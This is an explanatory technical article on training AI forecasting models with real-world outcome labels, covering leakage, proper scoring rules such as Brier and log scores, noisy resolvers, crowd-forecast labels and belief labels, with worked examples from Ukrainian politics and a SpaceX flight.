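# Training AI models on real-world outcomes that were unknown when the prediction was made

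## Background: how a later event becomes a training label

Most machine-learning models learn from labels. A label is the answer the model should have given to a training input, and the training program adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to the labels. For language models, the label usually comes from a supervisor, meaning a person or another model that judges what the right answer is. If a question is about an event that has not yet happened at the date of the input, the label can instead be an outcome label, which records what eventually happens.

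Developers like outcome labels partly because the news provides new ones every day at little cost. The labels also don't require anyone to judge a prediction well when it is made, which matters to researchers who expect to train models more capable than the people supervising them.

### One question, from the articles to the score

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on about 52,000 questions that other language models had written from news reports. In one sample question, the model must predict whom Ukraine's parliament will confirm as the new prime minister by 17 July 2025. The question includes a line of background explaining that parliament will vote on an appointment, and it specifies the source that will decide the answer (parliament's official announcement) and the form of the answer (a full name).

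The student, the model being trained, may see only information from before a cutoff date called the prediction time. As a precaution, Chandak and colleagues exclude articles from the last month before the resolution date, so for this question the latest articles allowed are from 17 June 2025. Their system searches a fixed archive of about a million articles and gives the student the five most relevant passages.

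The day before that limit, Komersant's *Svyrydenko may head the government instead of Shmyhal* (2025) reported a claim by Yaroslav Zheleznyak, a member of parliament. Citing three sources, he wrote that the president's office had decided to replace the prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, with the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. The article also contained reasons for doubt. Zheleznyak remarked that the government had had a tradition of dismissing Shmyhal every summer since 2020, and martial law forbade a change of cabinet until parliament amended the statute.

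Suppose the student receives this article and answers "Yulia Svyrydenko" with a probability of 0.6 (an invented figure). A firmer report came on 30 June, when Romaniuk and Mazurenko (2025) wrote in *Vice PM Yuliia Svyrydenko may head Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine* that a vote might come in July. The student never receives it. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s Parliament approves Svyrydenko as Prime Minister*, President Volodymyr Zelensky offered Svyrydenko the post on 14 July and Shmyhal's cabinet resigned on 16 July. The Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, then announced that 262 members had voted for her.

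This is the resolution, when the outcome becomes known and a resolver (a person or model with access to later sources) can record it. For this question, the answer came from *The Guardian*'s live blog of 17 July. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which consults later news and never sees the student's forecasts. The paper discards any question that this model cannot resolve with high confidence. Either way, the label is "Yulia Svyrydenko". It applies only to that date, so it did not change when she stepped down on 12 July 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

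In the last step, a small language model checks whether the student's answer and the label name the same person, and the answer is then scored. Chandak and colleagues give a correct answer with probability q a score of 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one −q². The student's 0.6 on Svyrydenko therefore scores 0.84, and 0.6 on Shmyhal would have scored −0.36. In a real case from their paper, the model was asked which country would face a new 25 per cent US tariff by 30 July 2025. It first answered South Korea with probability 0.85 and scored −0.722, because the correct answer was India. After 400 steps of training it still answered South Korea, but with probability 0.6, for a score of −0.360.

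The Ukrainian question is easier than it looks. It mentions a "new" prime minister and a coming vote, but in mid-June the main uncertainty was whether Shmyhal would leave at all. RBC-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy's next big decision*, published at the end of June, still found no confirmation that Zelensky had decided, though its sources agreed that Svyrydenko was the only candidate if Shmyhal resigned. The wording therefore reveals to the student that Shmyhal would leave, which was the harder part to predict. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information from after the prediction time reaches the student, here through the question.

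### A supervisor who reads the same articles

A fairer version would ask whether Svyrydenko will be prime minister by 17 July, yes or no. A supervisor who has followed Ukrainian politics for years might label that question on 17 June, using the same articles as the student, and discount rumours of a reshuffle. That habit is sensible. RBC-Ukraine noted that such rumours had circulated almost every summer and had always come to nothing, and that some insiders at first met the latest one with sarcasm. The supervisor would label this article and every similar one "no". Training would then reward the student for reproducing the habit, because the data consistently pair such articles with "no" and contain nothing that would let the student tell the habit from the truth.

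Outcome labels break that connection because the resolver uses information that the student's input doesn't contain. Six summers of rumours about Shmyhal, from 2020 to 2025, would yield five "no" labels and one "yes". A student could learn from them that such rumours occasionally come true, which the supervisor's labels would hide. A single outcome label can still mislead. Some of the insiders whom RBC-Ukraine interviewed put the chance of a change at more than 50 per cent, and others put it at 70. If Zelensky had waited until autumn, the label would have been "no" and a reasonable forecast of 0.6 would have scored badly. But the June articles would have contained no sign of that delay, so the student couldn't have learned a rule from it.

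Turtel and colleagues likewise argue that a language model acting as a judge can pass on its own biases and limitations when it re-evaluates the information the student already had. Their resolver is also a language model, and it differs from such a judge only in having access to later sources. They expect its errors to act as noise, but concede that their automated pipeline may introduce biases or gaps in coverage. If the resolver consistently misread one kind of event, the student would learn that misreading, much as it would learn a supervisor's.

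Real-world outcomes are of particular interest to people who work on supervising very capable models. Today's assistants learn largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they rate highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI pointed out that this works when the raters can tell good behaviour from bad, and that nobody could reliably check a million lines of intricate code from a superhuman assistant. A model trained on weak supervision might learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors.

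They tested the worry by analogy, using a small model as the supervisor. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, did better than its supervisor, so it didn't copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks it typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and nearly 80 per cent with an extra training term that favours confident predictions. Recovery was particularly poor, however, when training reward models for ChatGPT, the task closest to RLHF. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the student and supervisor have learned different things. If that is right, a student gains least from a supervisor that makes similar mistakes.

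Outcome labels avoid the problem of the weak supervisor, but only where events settle the question. The result of a vote in parliament, for example, doesn't depend on how clever the person recording it is. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) observed in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* that forecasting questions are hard to answer but eventually become easy to grade, whereas people may struggle to evaluate superior answers to open problems in philosophy or science.

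### Scores and calibration

A model that reports probabilities needs to be scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its true belief. Two such rules are common for yes/no questions. In both, p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The Brier score is the squared error, (p − y)². It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the answer was yes and ln(1 − p) if it was no. Its best value is 0, and worse forecasts score further below 0. Here are ten invented forecasts.

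| Probability of "yes" | Outcome | Number of forecasts | Brier score of each | Log score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | 3 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.8 | no | 2 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.2 | yes | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 0.2 | no | 4 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The mean Brier score is 0.22 and the mean log score is −0.64. These forecasts are only a little better than answering 0.5 every time, which would score 0.25 and −0.69.

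Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the five events forecast at 0.8, three happened, or 60 per cent, so the forecaster was overconfident there. Of the five at 0.2, one happened, or 20 per cent, which matches the forecast. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping forecasts into bins by probability, then averaging the gaps between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Here the ECE is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.1. Turtel and colleagues use ten bins.

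A low ECE does not prove skill. Four of the ten events happened, so a forecaster who answered 0.4 every time would have an ECE of zero. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.24, worse than the 0.22 in the table, because the forecasts never separate likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event does not happen, moving the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98 and the log score from −2.3 to −4.6. The log score falls without limit as the forecast approaches 1. Turtel and colleagues keep probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so their worst possible log score is about −6.9.

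For questions with several listed answers, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all the options and runs from 0 to 2. The rule for the Ukrainian question adapts this version to open-ended answers. Chandak and colleagues assume that the student gives zero probability to every answer except the one it names, which they admit is technically incorrect. They then reverse the sign of the score and add 1, so it runs from −1 to 1 and higher is better. Scores on these different scales can't be compared directly.

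In reinforcement learning, the student produces several answers to the same question, and the program scores each against the outcome label. An update then makes the reasoning behind the better answers more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely, though nobody grades the reasoning itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in most of this work, compares each answer with the average of its group. Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the outcome is yes. Their log scores are −1.20, −0.69, −0.36 and −0.22. Subtracting the mean of −0.62 gives training signals of −0.58, −0.07, +0.26 and +0.40. If the outcome were no, the signs would flip. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the spread of scores within the group, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) omits that step because it makes the size of the signal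 depend on which answers the student happened to produce.

### Past events as future ones

Training needs thousands of resolved questions, and waiting for that many events is slow. Developers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened, but only after the model's knowledge cutoff, which is the date of the latest text in its pretraining data (the large body of text from which it first learns). Because a language model's weights stop changing when training ends, it has not learned how these events turned out. Zou and colleagues contrasted this with people, who cannot practise by estimating the chance of the Soviet collapse as of 1980, since they already know the result.

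A later event is a valid training label only if the outcome is absent from both the model's input and its weights. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls an outcome in the input feature leakage and an outcome in the weights parametric leakage. Parametric leakage is hard to rule out because training cutoffs are often vague. Both Chandak and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3, an open model family released in April 2025 with no official cutoff. When asked for their cutoff, the models most often output October 2023 or June 2024. Chandak and colleagues therefore test only on events from May 2025 onward, and accept that some of their training questions may cover events before the cutoff. Turtel and colleagues state that all their training events fall after the cutoff, but nobody outside the developer can check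 that date. Their training questions start in July 2024 and their test questions in February 2025, both before the release.

A backtest tests a model on past events while giving it only information that predates them. The articles it receives must be dated carefully, because a single one with too early a date could reveal the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) assembled about 18.8 million news articles from March 2025 to May 2026 and dated each one from the publisher's metadata where possible. A model's pretraining text might also include the answers, so *AutoCast++* (2023) avoided newer language models when testing on events from mid-2021 onward.

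In a live test, forecasts are recorded before the events resolve, so no archive or pretraining text can contain the answers, but the test can't finish until the events do. Training can work the same way. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used questions that resolved only after the student model had made its attempts, so it couldn't look up the results even with web access. Training ended by 25 August 2026, and one set of test questions came from prediction markets (where people trade on the answers) that opened on or after 31 August.

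### From weather forecasts to language models

Weather forecasters faced the problem of grading probabilities long before language models existed. The Brier score is named after Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wrote that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale for rating how good forecasts were.

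Forecasting tournaments do the same for politics, economics and science. Participants give probabilities from a question's start date, revise them as news arrives, and receive a score for all their forecasts after the question resolves. The organisers publish the crowd's combined forecast. Good Judgment Open (2025), a tournament site, opened a question on 19 December 2025 about whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election in 2026. The question closes on 1 January 2027, and at one point the crowd put the chance of a yes at about 31 per cent.

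Forecasting tournaments gave language-model researchers questions with clear terms and human forecasts to compare against. An earlier dataset, ForecastQA (2021), relied on crowdworkers without forecasting experience, and Zou and colleagues judged many of its questions nonsensical or ambiguous. Their dataset, Autocast, paired 6,707 questions from three public tournaments with more than 200 gigabytes of news, sorted by date. They trained models on questions up to mid-2021 and tested them on questions that resolved over the following year.

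About half of their questions had not yet resolved, and for those they allowed the crowd's forecast to be the target instead of an outcome. They also trained one model to predict the average of the crowd's daily forecast and the eventual result, a label that combines a supervisor's judgement with an outcome. On yes/no questions their best model reached 65 per cent accuracy, against 92 per cent for the crowd's final forecast and 50 per cent for guessing. Xu and colleagues report that systems combining news retrieval with reasoning have since approached the accuracy of human forecasters on some question sets.

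## Theory: what a model learns from outcomes it cannot foresee

Zou and colleagues trained one of their models on a label that mixed the crowd's forecast with the eventual result. Whether this is a good idea depends on what a model learns from each part. A few lines of algebra show what it learns from the result.

### The expected score of a forecast

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting, at the end of 2023, whether SpaceX will complete an orbital flight before June 2024. Suppose a model reads the news up to the end of 2023 and answers with a probability p. Let q be the probability of a yes given everything in the model's input. Among a great many questions with similar articles, a share q would resolve yes. Nobody can observe q for a real question, so suppose it is 0.3.

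With probability q the flight succeeds and the Brier score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the squared distance between the forecast p and the true probability q, and it is zero if the student answers q. The other term, q(1 − q), doesn't contain p, so no forecast can reduce it. It measures how uncertain the event is given only the student's input.

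When q is 0.3, an answer of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, all of it from the random part. If the student learned to answer 0.6 from a supervisor who is too optimistic about rockets, its expected squared error would rise to 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. Answering 0.5 to every question would give a lower error of 0.25.

Brier worked through nearly the same case in 1950. It rained on three of the ten occasions in his example, and he showed that a forecaster who can't tell one day from another does best by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time. That forecaster scores 0.42, twice 0.21, because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Using a climate average of 0.2 would have scored 0.44. The real forecasts in his example, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19. Brier was concerned that earlier scoring systems encouraged "hedging", or forecasting something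 other than what the forecaster expected in order to score better.

The log score splits in the same way. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which equals

−[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + [q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

The bracket that contains p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The other bracket is the expected score of a forecaster who answers q, and again it does not depend on p. Here are both scores for an event with q = 0.3.

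| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | falls without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.79 |

Every proper scoring rule splits like this. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery 2005, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2007) proves it with a curve that shows, for every q, the best expected score on an event of probability q. The curve is convex, meaning that it bends upward everywhere. The straight line that touches the curve at p shows the expected score of a forecaster who answers p, and its height at q is that score when the true probability is q. Because a convex curve never dips below such a line, answering q is always best, and the gap between the curve and the line at q is the expected score lost by answering p instead.

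*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the result to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), whose work on scoring rules became one of the foundations of the theory of subjective probability. Savage also showed that for yes/no events a symmetric penalty must be proportional to (p − q)². Under the Brier score, the penalty for answering 0.6 when the truth is 0.3 is the same as for answering 0.3 when the truth is 0.6. Under the log score, the penalties are 0.184 and 0.192.

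Because q is unobservable, decomposing a forecaster's score in practice requires a method that uses only observed frequencies. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the usual reference, groups forecasts by their stated probability. The ten invented forecasts tabulated earlier, five at 0.8 and five at 0.2, had a mean Brier score of 0.22. The event occurred with frequency 0.6 in the first group, 0.2 in the second and 0.4 overall. The mean squared gap between stated probability and group frequency, which meteorologists call reliability, is 0.02. Resolution, the mean squared gap between group frequency and overall frequency, is 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, or 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

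Resolution depends on what the forecaster gets to read. Suppose SpaceX has a 0.5 chance of passing a preliminary test in February, and the flight then succeeds with probability 0.5 after a pass and 0.1 after a failure (all invented figures). The overall probability of success, q, is still 0.3. A forecaster who reads the test result can answer 0.5 or 0.1 accordingly, which lowers its expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. So the random part of the score is fixed only for a given input, and better articles can shrink it.

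For the same reason, Brier scores on different sets of questions are a poor way to compare forecasters. If the true probability is 0.05, a student who answers 0.15 has an expected score of about 0.06, far better than the 0.21 of a perfect forecaster on the SpaceX question. Gneiting and Raftery warn against such comparisons and describe the usual remedy, a skill score. It measures a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference as a share of the largest possible improvement. Skill scores are generally improper, so a forecaster can gain by hedging, but Murphy showed that for the Brier version this gain becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

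### Errors in the labels

The same algebra applies when the labels are not the true outcomes. If a share r of the questions with a given input are labelled "yes", a student who answers p has an expected training score of (p − r)² + r(1 − r), so its best answer is r. The rocket enthusiast's student learns 0.6 because 60 per cent of the labels are "yes". It also looks good during training, with an expected score of 0.24 against those labels, while a student who answered 0.3 would score a worse 0.33.

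Each label is the true outcome plus an error. The error is +1 if the resolver records a "no" as a "yes", −1 if it records a "yes" as a "no", and 0 if it is correct. Among questions with the same input, the share of "yes" labels is q plus the average error. Label errors therefore leave the student's target unchanged if they average zero for each input. An average of zero over the whole dataset isn't enough. If a resolver counts too many rocket launches as successes and too few election upsets, by equal amounts, the errors cancel in the total, but the student still learns to overestimate launch successes and underestimate upsets.

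The randomness of events meets the condition automatically, because q is the probability of the outcome given the input, so the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and q averages zero for any given input. If the flight fails because of a faulty valve that no December article mentions, the student learns only that flights described this way fail about 70 per cent of the time.

Errors can distort what the student learns even if it can't predict them. Suppose 30 per cent of questions resolved yes, and a careless resolver flips 10 per cent of all labels at random. The share of "yes" labels becomes 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.34, so the student learns 34 per cent instead of 30. Nobody could have guessed which labels the resolver would flip, but the errors don't average zero because there were more "no" labels to flip than "yes" labels. The next table also includes a resolver that misses 10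 per cent of the events that did happen, as it might when it finds no report of them, and otherwise makes no mistakes.

| True probability q | Target with 10% of labels flipped | Target with 10% of "yes" events missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.045 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The shift from 0.30 to 0.34 adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. Random flips distort forecasts of rare events more, since a student that should forecast 5 per cent learns to forecast 14. If the resolver's flip rate is known and uniform, here 10 per cent, the developer can undo the shift by subtracting 0.1 from the forecast and dividing the result by 0.8. Audits can measure a resolver's error rate, but the rate is unlikely to be the same for every kind of question.

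The choice of scoring rule doesn't remove the bias, because the same prediction is optimal under the Brier and log scores for any given share of "yes" labels, but it does affect how much a single wrong label disturbs training. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) train a model to route court letters to the right office. They add a Brier score to the log score partly because the Brier score is bounded, which keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating training.

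Errors that the student can predict from its input are worse, since they can be large and all be in the same direction. If the resolver tends to treat a company's announcement of success as proof of success, the student learns to raise its forecast after reading such an announcement.

A supervisor who reads the same articles as the student is the extreme case, though even those labels aren't necessarily harmful. If the supervisor knew that q was 0.3 and wrote "0.3", the label would be perfect. But if the same supervisor had to choose between "yes" and "no", the sensible choice would be "no" every time, and the student would learn to answer 0. The student's expected Brier score would be 0.30, as bad as the rocket enthusiast's.

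### How many outcomes it takes

An event with a true probability of 0.3 still gets an outcome label of 0 or 1. The label's standard deviation is the square root of 0.21, or about 0.46, so the average of n independent labels has a standard error of 0.46 divided by the square root of n. If we require a difference of two standard errors, telling 0.3 from 0.6 takes about 10 outcomes, telling 0.3 from 0.34 takes about 525, and estimating the probability to within 0.01 takes about 8,400.

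The student has to pool similar questions because it never sees the same input 8,400 times. The effective n is therefore the number of questions similar enough that what the student learns from one applies to the others. Lee and colleagues point out that this number can be small. US presidential elections, for example, happen only once every four years, and elections in other countries differ enough that it is hard to generalise from one to another.

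Events that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent events. For example, whether Shmyhal would resign as Ukraine's prime minister, whether parliament would vote by 17 July and whether Svyrydenko would win all depended on one decision by Zelensky. If the outcomes of n questions have a correlation of ρ with one another given the student's input, their average is only as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones and a thousand to just under ten, and adding more questions on the same cause never raises the total above ten. At a correlation of 1, any number of questions is equivalent to one.

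The same problem affects tests. Antunes and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of their results by resampling whole scenarios instead of single decisions, because decisions from one scenario are correlated. Ruzbahani (2026) resamples whole incidents in *Gather or Act?*, a study of how to respond to faults in a chemical plant.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, Levy (2025) tried to measure directly how much noisy labels impair learning. He took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. One copy of a small Qwen model trained on the true answers. Another trained on weighted coin flips, so that a problem with the answer 30 had the label 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A third was rewarded only for writing its answer in the right format. After 512 examples, the model trained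 on true answers was correct on about 75 per cent of problems, the one trained on coin flips on about 65 per cent, and the one rewarded only for format on about 67.5 per cent.

At this scale, training on the coin flips was worse than not training on them, although their average was exactly right. The results were also unstable, as expected with 512 labels that each have a standard deviation of 43 to 50 points. Levy's first two runs used different coin flips, and the model came out near the format-only model in one run and near the model trained on true answers in the other. Levy concludes that models can probably learn from sampled outcomes, but that true probabilities would make training orders of magnitude faster. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because it used a version of GRPO that Levy later learned encourages overconfidence. He wrote in a later note that this weakens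 his outcome-based results.

### Crowd forecasts as labels

The true probabilities of real events are unknown, and the closest available substitute is the crowd's forecast. Levy used the prices of the 512 busiest yes/no questions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of 0.3. He scored each model by its average log score, with the market price in place of the true probability q. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42 in training, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 on the same questions. When Levy trained on real outcomes instead, his models ended up predicting 50 per cent for every question.

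The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the outcome questions also came from other sites and the student had to look things up in old versions of Wikipedia articles instead of receiving a summary. Scoring against the market price also measures only how closely a model agrees with the market. If the market were wrong in some regular way, a model that had learned the same mistake would score better than one that hadn't.

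When a student trains on crowd labels, its forecast again depends on the average label for its input. The crowd may have read more than the student, which does no harm if the crowd is well calibrated. In the SpaceX example, a crowd that had seen the February test would say 0.5 or 0.1, which average 0.3. Random errors, such as those of a market with few traders, average out over many questions, so a student could in principle forecast better than the prices it learned from. The crowd's consistent errors don't average out, so Lee and colleagues doubt that training on market forecasts alone can produce a model that beats the market.

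Suppose the crowd's forecasts are consistently 0.05 too high. A student that learns them perfectly has a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, on every question, however much data it has. The average of n independent outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, which is more than 0.0025 until n reaches 84, so the crowd's forecast is the better label when there are fewer than 84 questions. If the crowd is 0.1 too high, the outcomes are the better label from about 21 questions onward.

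Lee and colleagues simulated this trade-off. Their model of the SpaceX question has an intermediate stage, like the February test, and uses the probability that the test goes well, the probability that the flight succeeds after a good test, and the probability that it succeeds after a bad one. They added errors to the crowd's estimates of all three, then compared the average market forecast with the average outcome over many simulated repetitions. The average market forecast was closer to the truth when there were few repetitions, but the average outcome was closer when there were many. This switch took fewer repetitions when the crowd's consistent errors were larger. They chose the errors to illustrate different patterns, so the simulation doesn't show how many repetitions the switch would take for real questions.

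A market forecast made after the question date but before the outcome can be a better label than both. In the example, the price after the test would be 0.5 or 0.1. It still averages 0.3, but its variance is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcome. The price includes the crowd's errors about the flight itself, but the crowd no longer has to estimate the chance of passing the test. Lee and colleagues found this label most useful when that chance was hard to estimate and the number of similar questions was moderate.

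A training label can also combine the crowd's forecast with the outcome. Zou and colleagues average the two. If the crowd's forecast is 0.4 and the true probability is 0.3, the average has an expected value of 0.35, which halves the crowd's error, and a quarter of the outcome label's variance. Lee and colleagues describe another mixture, from Halawi and colleagues, that counts a forecast as correct if it lies within 15 percentage points of the market's in the direction of the outcome. If the market's forecast is 60 per cent and the event happens, any forecast from 60 to 75 per cent counts as correct.

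### Averaging over what the evidence allows

If an event can be rerun, noise can be removed without relying on a crowd. Ruzbahani simulated a chemical plant in which a group of sensor readings freezes. Either the network link or the module that digitises the readings has failed, and the operator can't tell which from the readings. A link takes about 40 minutes to repair and a module about an hour to replace, and after the wrong repair the plant keeps drifting toward an emergency shutdown. Tracing the link takes two minutes and nearly always shows which one failed.

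The labels in this study are costs, so lower is better. A "hindsight label" is an outcome label, the cost of an action in a simulation with the fault that actually occurred. For a "belief label", Ruzbahani also replays the same history with the other fault and averages the two costs, weighting each by the probability of its fault given the evidence so far. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.3 that the module is at fault and 0.7 that the link is. Repairing the link costs 2 points if the link is at fault and 102 if the module is, because the plant then shuts down. The hindsight label for that repair is 2 or 102, depending on which fault occurred, while the belief label is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 102 = 32 in both cases.

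Ruzbahani proves that the two kinds of label have the same average given the student's input, and that belief labels have a lower variance. The variance falls by at least the product of the two probabilities and the squared difference between the costs, here 0.3 × 0.7 × 100², or 2,100. The proof holds only if the fault probabilities are correct and the remaining noise in the simulation doesn't depend on which fault is real. It also applies only to training rules whose best answer is the average, such as squared error. One of Ruzbahani's models uses a different rule, so the result holds for it only approximately.

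In a test set with many difficult incidents, a decision rule that learned from belief labels had 11 per cent lower regret than the same rule trained on hindsight labels. Regret measures how much worse a decision is than the best action available. In ambiguous cases without a backup channel for the readings, the reduction was 27 per cent. With a more natural mix of incidents, the reduction was small and not statistically significant, presumably because few of those decisions had much at stake. Labels based on a single fault instead of an average did worse than hindsight labels, much like the earlier case of the well-informed supervisor who must answer yes or no.

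The study also found that hindsight labels are unsuitable for judging when to gather evidence, even with unlimited data. Under these labels, gathering evidence first was the best action in only 1.1 to 1.3 per cent of decisions, because in a world where the cause is already fixed, the right repair always looks better than tracing the link. Under belief labels, it was the best action in 15.5 per cent of ambiguous decisions in the natural mix and 33.1 per cent in the difficult cases without a backup. Outcomes can be used to score a probability fairly, but the action that turned out best was not necessarily the wisest choice at the time.

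We can't rerun the winter of 2023 to get a different result for SpaceX's test, so a person or model would have to estimate the weights to make belief labels for news events. The student can learn any error in those estimates that follows from the evidence. Ruzbahani found that belief labels tolerated moderate errors in the weights, but the correct weights were known in that study because they came from the simulator's settings. Ruzbahani also checked every planned comparison against hindsight labels, because those don't depend on the weights. For questions without a market, Lee and colleagues suggest using a forecast that the model itself makes later, when it has more news, as a rough substitute.

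For the SpaceX question the options compare as follows. The variances leave out disagreement within the crowd.

| Label | Average label when q = 0.3 | Variance of one label | Source of lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.3 | 0.21 | the resolver's mistakes |
| Crowd forecast at the question date | 0.3 plus the crowd's consistent error | near 0 | the crowd's view of the test and the flight |
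| Crowd forecast after the test | 0.3 plus a usually smaller error | 0.04 | the crowd's view of the flight |
| Average of crowd forecast and outcome | 0.3 plus half the crowd's error | 0.05 | half of the crowd's error, half of the resolver's |
| Belief label | 0.3 | 0 if it averages over every unknown | wrong weights |

### Limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar questions

The algebra concerns expected scores, but a model trains on a finite list of questions, each with one recorded outcome. Gneiting and Raftery note that a model fitted with a strictly proper score approaches the truth as the number of observations grows without limit. On a finite list, a model can reach the lowest possible loss, a Brier score of zero, by memorising the outcomes and answering 1 or 0 to each question. Lee and colleagues warn that forecasts drift towards 0 and 100 per cent after enough passes through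 the training data, and they suggest stopping early. If the model then answered 1 to a random three in ten new questions and 0 to the rest, its expected score at q = 0.3 would be 0.42, twice the 0.21 it would get by always answering 0.3.

When a student can't reach q everywhere, the scoring rule affects where it falls short. A proper score for yes/no events amounts to a weighted average of the losses of people who act on the forecast at different thresholds, such as one who cancels a trip if the risk exceeds 1 per cent and another who cancels only if it exceeds 50 per cent. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight. The log score gives a threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is about 25 times as much at 1 per cent as at 50 per cent. A student with limited capacity will therefore devote more of that capacity to very rare and very likely events under the log score than under the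 Brier score.

Optimisation adds problems of its own. A language model that writes out its reasoning and then a number can't adjust the number smoothly, so developers use reinforcement learning. Antunes and colleagues show what this costs in a simpler setting, where the model holds explicit probabilities for a list of options. Suppose it picks option a with probability p_a and receives the reward c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. The expected update is

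Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)²,

in which ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase. This is half of the step that would reduce the Brier score directly, so on average both methods pull towards the same answer. The sampling adds variance on top of the randomness of events, and Antunes and colleagues avoid it by training on the score itself whenever they know the right label. A plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one isn't a proper score at all, and they expect it to produce overconfidence. Some versions of GRPO shift the target too, even with a proper score. The algebra also treats q as fixed, which fails when a forecast changes a decision and so the outcome.

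Finally, q is the share of "yes" among the questions in the training set, which can differ from the share in the world even if every label is correct. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, but events that don't happen often leave no clear report, so a developer discards half of them as unresolvable. The share of "yes" in the training set is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Leakage has a similar effect. A student trained on articles that give away the result learns to rely on them, but no such articles exist when it predicts real future events.

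The same difficulty arises with time, because developers take their questions from the months after a model's knowledge cutoff, and those months may be unusual. Lee and colleagues give the example of a student that learns to predict economic indicators during a boom. Its probabilities could be perfect for every question during the boom but wrong in the next recession, and more questions from the same period wouldn't help.

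## Audits of the data: how questions are written, dated and resolved

The theory assumes that each label records what happened and that the student's input contains nothing from after the prediction time. Whether a real dataset meets these conditions depends on how its makers write the questions, date the articles and look up the answers. Turtel and colleagues wrote each question before looking for the outcome, while Chandak and colleagues started from an article that reported it. Both groups used language models for most of this work.

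### From news to training questions

The Future-as-Label pipeline of Turtel and colleagues uses English-language news from public outlets. It converts the publishers' timestamps to a common time zone and drops articles whose date is missing or ambiguous. For each example, it sets a prediction time and generates a yes/no question about a later event, using only articles published before that time. The questions cover areas such as politics, economics and corporate actions, and they resolve within days or weeks.

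Gemini 2.5 Flash then searches a broader pool of later news and archives for the outcome, and the date of the earliest source that supports it becomes the resolution date. The dataset has 5,620 questions, 5,120 for training and 500 for testing.

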